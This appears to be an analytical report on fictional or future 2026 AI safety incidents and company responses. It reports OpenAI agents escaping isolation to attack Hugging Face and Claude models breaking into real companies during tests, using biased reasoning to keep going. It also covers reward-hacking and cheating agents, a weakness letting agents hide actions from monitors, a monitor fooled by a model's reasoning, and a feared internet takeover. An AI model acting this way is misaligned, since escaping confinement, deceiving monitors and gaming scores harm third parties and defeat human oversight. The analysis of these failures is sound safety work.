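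Such monitoring may also get harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says companies may need to slow down as AI takes over more research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). On the day he called for a slowdown, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a person (Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). People can't read most of what the agents do at that scale, so OpenAI has to rely on other AI systems to pick out what deserves attention.

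Even a perfect alert would only have given OpenAI a chance to act. In June, its staff had two weeks' warning and knew which run was responsible. An extra day's warning in July would have helped only if staff had responded differently, which depends more on the 30-minute rule than on the detector.

### Pauses and computing power

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once it judged it safe. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

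In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. It did so partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because early evidence suggested that Astra, its next model, might cross the company's "critical" threshold for dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it collected evidence from smaller ones. This hold is more interesting than the two-week pause because its end depended on evidence about safety rather than on a date.

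Other research continued, some of it on the new secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work there first, so the slowdown gave that work some chance to catch up. As with Microsoft's halt in 2002, the time was useful mainly because engineers used it to change the systems they were going back to.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. He also said OpenAI now monitors all training runs and that its research and security teams hand work to each other faster.

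The figure has some of the same problems as the 20% pledge of 2023. *Media Monitor*'s summary doesn't define safety work or specify how long the shift will last, and no outside auditor has confirmed the amount. Monitoring could account for most of the shift. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If running those models took a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would take 5% of the total, which is the entire shift at the lower end of Chen's range. That might leave no additional computing power for the kind of research Superalignment had wanted to do.

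In one respect, the new spending is easier to check than the pledge was, because an auditor would not have to decide what counts as safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI specified which work must be monitored, and that rule determines the cost. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for every use of Astra with tools. An auditor could sample those runs and count how many OpenAI had monitored.

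### The September incident

On 20 September another research model got limited internet access, this time by using a configuration error. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. *Media Monitor* describes this as the first such escape since OpenAI took preventive measures. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, so the pause began on the day of the incident.

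The August measures had therefore not made the isolation reliable. OpenAI said in August that it had designed its new controls so that no single compromised service would be enough to let an agent reach the internet, but in September one configuration error seems to have been enough. OpenAI was still making the changes, so the error may have been in an unfinished part of the system, but OpenAI had let the model train there anyway.

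OpenAI responded much better in September than in June or July. In June, staff let a run continue after finding that its agents were misusing the network. In September, the company stopped far more than the affected run, apparently within a day. This is some evidence that it had changed how it decides to stop work. But managers had strong reasons to be cautious after two months of public criticism and official inquiries. A better test of the new rules will be whether staff still stop work without outside scrutiny.

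During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems. OpenAI says the agents found configuration errors and previously unknown software flaws that let them escape from isolated environments, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI had already attacked its own systems during the August pause. Either it missed these weaknesses then or they appeared afterwards, which is possible because its engineers were changing the systems quickly. OpenAI warned in its technical report that ordinary changes often introduce security gaps, so it will have to keep repeating such tests.

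These findings also count against Chen's explanation. He told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes were one cluster in May and June involving a few models and testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. This amounts to blaming a special cause. But the September escape came after OpenAI had dropped those procedures, and its agents then found several more ways out. This evidence better fits a common cause, such as complicated research systems whose weaknesses agents can find faster than engineers do.

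OpenAI gave a more favourable reading, saying that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. If the monitors work, the easy routes are less dangerous, because staff could stop the agents. But then the isolation isn't enough by itself, and safety depends on staff responding to the alerts.

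OpenAI resumed training without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is simpler to enforce than a list of permitted sites, and it resembles Microsoft's ban on a whole class of risky functions. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to have direct internet access either, so the restriction's success depends on whether the barrier holds. Unless OpenAI keeps trying to break the barrier, a longer period without escapes won't be evidence that it works.

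### Critics and OpenAI's replies

Critics disagree about what kind of failure this was. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the agents as rogue. She argued that this confuses autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that OpenAI had assigned to the AI and given it access to carry out. OpenAI's own evidence that training had rewarded cheating supports her argument. An outside expert quoted by Scientific American called letting the agents get as far as they did "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

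Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed. She expected AI's abilities to grow very quickly over the following six months and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. If she is right, repairing each weakness after an incident is a poor strategy, however fast the repairs are. That would be a reason to slow down until the new safeguards have passed demanding tests.

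OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Two of these were OpenAI's choices, and the third had been visible to its staff since May. The incident also became harder to call an outlier as OpenAI reviewed its records. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The Australian government said it had waited 84 days to hear about a breach of the national healthcare system. OpenAI's plan mentions notifying affected parties where appropriate but sets no deadline.

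An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the report that staff had warned executives by saying that the company kept improving its security and recognised a need to move faster. The spokesperson also said it had slowed development and held back models that did not meet its safety standard. The pauses support the claim that it slowed development, but they don't explain why the earlier warnings hadn't led to better monitoring.

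OpenAI has also limited its commitment to slowing down. In September it said it would slow or stop work whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but it kept the power to decide what was unacceptable. Chen said that the company would not fall far behind the most advanced AI and that it wanted to set a norm for the industry. He also argued that OpenAI's continued existence matters because it cares about alignment. A company that sincerely believes this may find it hard to accept a long delay, since every month behind its competitors would seem to reduce its influence on safety.

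METR and Redwood provided some independent evidence on 22 October, when they reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This matters for OpenAI's claim about earlier warning, because a monitor can't flag actions it never receives. The review took place earlier in 2026, so it may describe the system before some of the repairs. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Verifying them would take a second review, preferably one in which the reviewers could choose the period and systems they examined, which METR's investigators could not do in the summer.

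## Anthropic, Meta and Google after misconfigured tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. The same day it found signs that its Claude models had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found three cases in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

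### One contractor and at least two developers

All three cases happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI models. Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. The earliest intrusions happened in April, and nobody noticed them for about three months.

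Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how dangerous an open connection is, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had one. The count was also incomplete, because Anthropic's first search missed a set of tests that it found in August while collecting records for METR. Those tests included a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

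Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that misses a third of all intrusions would still find all four known ones about one time in five.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company, and Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases and names Irregular as the tester in Meta's, but names no contractor in Google's. Irregular was also involved in all four of Anthropic's cases, but it is unclear whether it was involved in Google's.

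Anthropic and Meta shared a supplier, which makes it harder for either to treat its case as a one-off. If the same fault left both companies' tests open, it was a common cause in Shewhart's sense and could have led to an intrusion for any customer with a capable enough model. Anthropic's tests with this supplier went wrong in January and again in April or later, with four different models.

It also means that there were fewer separate causes than incidents. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein wrote that two such announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's announcement a week later was weaker evidence of a pattern than it seemed, because the incident it described may have had the same cause as Anthropic's. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of a closed system, so tests had gone wrong in at least two ways, and perhaps in a third at Google.

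Irregular's customers share responsibility for what happened. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, could have prevented the intrusions or exposed the problem sooner. Changing contractors alone would have left it just as exposed to the next contractor's mistakes. Developers also hire outside testers partly to get an independent view, and they lose some of that independence if they all hire the same one. This could also happen with METR, which has examined OpenAI's agents and has now agreed to examine Anthropic's.

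### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too much on Claude's written reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its run, the case that worried them most, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The hints changed its behaviour little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company and continued anyway. A third, an internal research model, stopped after identifying its target as real, but it kept going in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

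Anthropic now attributes the cases partly to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. An incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August supports this view. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so misconfiguration cannot explain the unauthorised actions the model took.

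Each of the four intrusions required both an open connection and a model that would keep going. Closing the connection would have prevented all four, but it would not have changed the models.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises are partly to blame, especially ones that a model can cheat at or can't solve honestly. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such exercises. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad exercises can produce this kind of recklessness, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. When Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning, it found no single root cause.

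### The measures of August

In response, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new practices for the organisations that run them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

Anthropic, Meta and Google now have to keep tests off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test begins, they must let the model try to escape under close supervision. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, a step missing from OpenAI's plan. Finally, at almost no cost, they must tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no internet access.

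Most of these are process changes that directly address what went wrong. Their weakness is that they depend on the partners' commitment. The July cases began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner, so Anthropic would be safer if its own staff also checked the connections.

Anthropic also built a monitor for its own tests that blocks any action resembling an escape attempt, ends the task and then alerts a person. Fortune (2026) compares this with OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Stopping the task before anyone checks the alert suits tests better, because a false alarm ends only one task and nobody has to decide under pressure.

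Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. It told Axios that the pauses were meant to give it time to install live monitoring and strengthen its isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some exercises were still awaiting human review.

Anthropic had gone further in April, when it stopped all changes to the training exercises it used in production for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It had been creating exercises faster than it could vet them, much like the software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up with AI-written code. It flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems such as cheating and broken tasks, and let them back in only after someone had fixed them.

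Even then, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed exercises stayed in use. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, which should help more than a better detector would.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios lists this alongside the training pauses, but Anthropic began moving the engineers in April, three months before it knew about the intrusions. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict security criteria before returning to its old work. Most teams had done so by early summer.

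Much of this work was complete before the July discoveries. Anthropic says that the effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones, and that its internal security played no part in the intrusions. The engineers were protecting the company against other dangers, such as hackers stealing its models. That work may have been worthwhile, but the figure of 150 does not measure Anthropic's response to the July failure.

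### The measures of November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes AI legislation and describes the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of those steps. The table sorts them together with the earlier ones.

| Measure | Type | What its number measures |
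|---|---|---|
| **April:** about 150 product engineers moved | Capacity spending, with a pause in new features | Effort |
| **April:** training exercises frozen for a month, over 10% flagged | Pacing and process change | Faults found |
| **July–August:** outside cyber evaluations halted until new practices were in place | Pacing, then process change | No number given |
| **July–August:** higher-risk training paused for several weeks | Pacing, then a new check | Time |
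| **November:** next model's training delayed by at least six weeks | Pacing | Time |
| **November:** more than 100 further staff moved to safety work | Capacity spending | Effort |
| **November:** more than 18,000 security issues fixed | Appraisal and repair | Activity |
| **November:** highly restricted computing clusters | Prevention, with capital spending | No number given |
| **November:** 14-day wait before a new model helps with capabilities research | Process change that slows research | Time |

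None of these numbers is a count of failures. The 18,000 issues are the most impressive figure, but like Microsoft's count of Windows flaws, it grows with the effort put into searching. It doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, and Amodei called the scale typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The number of issues a fresh search finds after the repairs would be more useful.

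In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. The 100 or more people joining them also come from the teams that build the models, and include senior leaders. Moving these staff may do more than strengthen safety work, because it also takes them away from work on capabilities and so slows development a little. An indefinite move is harder to undo quietly than the temporary one in April.

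Anthropic's best evidence of fewer failures comes from a simulation of the test that Mythos 5 had mishandled. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result, partly because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on related tests, so almost any model would do better by comparison. The newer models have probably improved, but 30% is still far too high to rely on them to avoid harm if a test's isolation fails.

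The live monitor reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tried it on the known incidents. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument for being in a simulation. METR had the same trouble with the AI system it used to read the OpenAI transcripts.

The value of the 14-day wait depends on what Anthropic does during it. Its tests before release didn't reveal that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree, and two more weeks of the same tests probably wouldn't have either. Anthropic has since added an exercise with a deliberate misconfiguration and no permitted solution, and a test like that could find the problem within two weeks.

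### The February change to the pausing policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that a new version dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

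*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* offers one argument for looser commitments. Governments will find it easier to require a safety practice if many developers adopt or publicly support it, and this can work even when no developer's promise is unconditional. That may be true of influencing the law, but looser commitments give less assurance about what Anthropic will do before a law exists.

The November delay shows that Anthropic will still slow down without being forced to. But Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and the company chose the timing. The old pledge would have mattered most when a rival was close behind and safeguards were not ready. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant, and every week of delay shortens any lead it has.

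### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Amodei said the delay was mainly to give Anthropic time to protect its next model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks substantial in such a close race.

This has some support. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, losing six weeks of work sets Anthropic back as much as losing twelve weeks would have a year earlier. But the estimate is also a reason to doubt that six weeks is enough, because safety staff now have less time to deal with each improvement.

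The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to begin training. The post also points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month.

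The delay was probably real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because Anthropic reported it in its prospectus and a company can face legal penalties for a false statement to investors. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay after its stock market debut on 19 November to raise its share price.

Announcing it again may still have been good for business. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), and they rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day. The rise suggests investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but it isn't evidence of Amodei's motives.

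Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic kept selling new products, with releases in September and on 9 November. But Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, which could cost it revenue sooner than delaying training would.

Safety and commercial interest overlap most in the restricted clusters, which make it harder for a hostile government to steal a dangerous model and protect Anthropic's trade secrets from competitors. The company would have good reason to build them even if it cared only about profit. As with OpenAI's promise of computing power, a total for Anthropic's safety spending would mean little unless the company said how it counted such projects.

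Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days. He calls the company's own measures first steps towards the framework he proposes, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Competition probably explains much of the gap, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. Yet Anthropic has not shown that 14 days is long enough to assess a model. Once a model is cleared for internal use, Anthropic can also use it for security, alignment and safety work without waiting, and it decides what counts as such work.

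*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of both waits using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI speeds up research, but the reasoning holds more generally, because a company that often finishes new models will always have a fairly recent one to work with.

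Some critics want much more than a longer wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

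The blogger thezvi is more concerned about enforcement. He praises Anthropic and OpenAI for agreeing to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, but says that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. The written terms of METR's agreement to investigate the four intrusions look better. They cover records from outside the period of the incidents, let employees share confidential information and allow eight weeks for the work, with the option of more. OpenAI gave METR's investigators a few days in its offices.

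### Meta and Google

Far less is known about what Meta and Google did.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 30 July, within a week of finding the first three cases | 5 August | 18 September, about four months after the intrusions |
| What led to it | A review after OpenAI's announcement | Unclear | An inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |
| Outside tester | Irregular | Irregular | Unclear |
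| Explanation | Misconfiguration, later also misalignment | Misconfiguration | Unclear |
| Records searched | 141,006, then about 481 million | Unclear | Unclear |

Meta's explanation matches Anthropic's first one, which Anthropic later found incomplete. A misconfiguration can explain how Muse reached the internet, but not why it attacked a real company. To find out why, Meta would have to study the model's behaviour, as Anthropic did. Its answer might differ from Anthropic's because Muse was trained differently.

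It is unclear when Google learned of the intrusions. If it found out only in September, its monitoring was as poor as Anthropic's had been. If it knew in May, it kept quiet while three competitors disclosed similar cases. An earlier warning might have led those competitors to check their own tests before July, since Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had published what its agents did.

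## Whether AI safety failures are a matter of money, process, pace or missing knowledge

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to the failures of 2026 with money, new rules and delay at once, so it's unclear from their actions which remedy they think removes the cause. People in and around the industry have been more willing to choose. Some would spend a much larger share of research money on safety, copy the working methods of airports and nuclear plants, or slow development. Others think nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe, so none of these would be enough without new science.

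### A third of the research budget

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In the article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

The case for a fixed share for safety is that a company earns the profit from a more capable model, while much of the harm from an unsafe one falls on other people, so the company will tend to spend less on safety than those people would want. A fixed share would also be harder to cut than the computing power of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which managers reassessed every quarter.

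But a company could meet the target by relabelling ordinary work as safety, and OpenAI could have met its 20% pledge the same way. The publication figure is evidence that safety got little attention, but it doesn't establish that this caused any particular failure. Finding the open internet connection in its hacking tests would have cost Anthropic almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues also called for regulation, so they evidently didn't expect money to be enough.

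Stephen Casper, an AI researcher who is joining Harvard's school of government, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause in AI development but wants to halt work on aligning superintelligent systems with "their creators' goals". He worries more about a few companies holding very powerful AI than about AI escaping control, and better alignment could make those companies stronger. His objection doesn't apply to all safety spending, since isolating a test from the internet, for example, gives a company little extra power.

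### What computing power bought in one experiment

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in other models. The faults included sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic would benefit if AI could do this work.

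For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the other four to read.

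The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. With two tests, closing half the gap on both gives 0.5, but closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives only 0.3, so an agent gained little by concentrating on one test and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

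| Check on the methods | Result |
|---|---|
| A test the agents had never seen | Top method beat the original model on all ten faults |
| Simulated conversations designed to bring out the fault | Chosen method did better on almost every fault and length of conversation |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The improvement remained |
| Ideas from 28 experienced researchers | Agents beat the best idea on all seven faults the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average |

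The comparison with people is the weakest of these results, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write one proposal and could not revise it after seeing how it did, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods had no effect, but random error moved their scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still appear about 5 points better than the original model. The hidden test is more convincing because the agents could not tune their methods to it.

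An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score, so the 65% probably exaggerates how close the two versions were in other respects. The trial was a modest version of what OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped to do.

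So spending on computing power can fix faults that somebody has already defined and learned to measure. Even then, the way the agents worked seems to have mattered. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents working on sycophancy from reading one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the survey of earlier research cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison used a single run, so the differences could be partly luck. They still suggest that an organisation could waste computing power by stopping its researchers from sharing results.

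The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though none of these was a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. In most cases an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating, so the checks were probably not independent. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating they caught. As AI agents do more safety research, developers will need money and staff to check it.

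### Methods from airports and nuclear plants

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw those for 12 major launches. In October 2026 he explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he said AI companies urgently need to rely more on safety expertise from other fields and to have new science before they build much more capable systems.

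The first change concerns process. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". The company calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Robinson told NPR that this had worked well for chatbots, in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). But he argues that it "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, and each failure can do more harm as the systems become more capable.

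His alternative is redundancy. If a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box before a flight, other safeguards should keep the mistake from causing a crash. Several of the 2026 failures had no such backup. A single misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor gave Anthropic's models access to the internet, and a dangerous test at OpenAI continued because of one piece of advice.

Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, since a company that buys computing power on OpenAI's scale could hire a few aviation engineers. It seems OpenAI didn't think it needed them.

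Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and has since left the company (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*), called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". He added that practices that had worked a year earlier, for the models of 2025, could no longer prevent serious incidents. He overrates OpenAI's earlier methods, since the company released the update that made its model flatter users in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Achiam's reply, also rejects the idea that the need for better practices is new.

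Mowshowitz quotes an exchange about trial and error. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment". He still thinks companies should learn from use what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with flaws they know about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Roon's point is fair for faults that nobody could have foreseen, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a poor example of one, because OpenAI's staff had known since May that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

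The comparison with aviation has limits. Airlines learned many of their safety rules by investigating crashes, a form of the trial and error that Robinson wants AI companies to give up. He asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, but other industries had to fail many times before they came close to that. Redundancy also works best when the layers fail for different reasons, and an AI agent trying to finish an impossible task may search for gaps in the next layer of protection, which a tired mechanic doesn't do.

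Companies can also hire experts without giving them authority. Oil refining already had process safety specialists in 2005, yet BP refused many of its own staff's requests. Robinson seems aware of this, since he wrote about culture and told NPR that government could make redundancy an expectation. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his basic argument as a case for regulating AI like nuclear power or aviation.

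OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring to catch misbehaviour earlier in training. Both are forms of appraisal, and neither addresses his complaint about a culture of rushing from one launch to the next.

### Slowing down so that safety can catch up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Anthropic had tried to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, but over the previous few months Amodei had become convinced that the risks required even more caution. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which made progress much faster. The other was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared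 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

His best argument is that extra time would be useful now. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

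He may be too dismissive of a pause in 2023. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team that July because it thought useful research was already possible, and the team's researchers later complained of too little computing power rather than too few ideas. A pause would also have given companies time to build better isolation and decide who could stop a test.

Chen and colleagues' study suggests why money can't always replace time. Their agents could try about 150 methods for each fault because each method took only half an hour of training. The researchers warn that harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so safety research may progress more slowly than capabilities.

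If each trial took three days, five agents trying 150 methods would need 30 rounds, or 90 days. Fifty agents could finish in three rounds, or nine days, but in the last round they would have only two earlier rounds of results to build on. Spending more speeds up research when experiments can run side by side, but it helps much less when each experiment depends on the results of the last, as Brooks found with debugging.

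Officials in the United States and Israel warn that a slowdown by democracies alone could give authoritarian governments a decisive lead, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Amodei accepts this danger, so his plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and finally to agreements with other governments. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own. If the later steps fail, the argument for pacing supports only a short slowdown, like the one Anthropic began in November.

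Others accept the danger but want a technical fix rather than a slowdown. Ynet reports that Nvidia and other hardware companies favour strict engineering controls, and that Nvidia has launched a security platform to confine agents. Nvidia has a financial reason to prefer this approach, because it sells chips to the companies that would slow down. Better confinement would help at any pace of development, but by itself it would not make the agents behave less recklessly.

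Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, including against rogue agents. This need could be an argument for moving faster, but in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki says it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that the idea of AI wiping out humanity is "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction. Even if he is right, Amodei's more immediate fear about the internet doesn't depend on human extinction. But Amodei's prediction of 6 to 12 months is still a guess, and he doesn't say how he arrived at it.

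A coordinated slowdown could also serve the leading companies' commercial interests. It would let Anthropic do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", in Amodei's words, and it could protect the leading companies from newer competitors. That is a reason to have outsiders set the terms, though the argument that safety work needs more time could be sound whoever benefits.

### When nobody knows how

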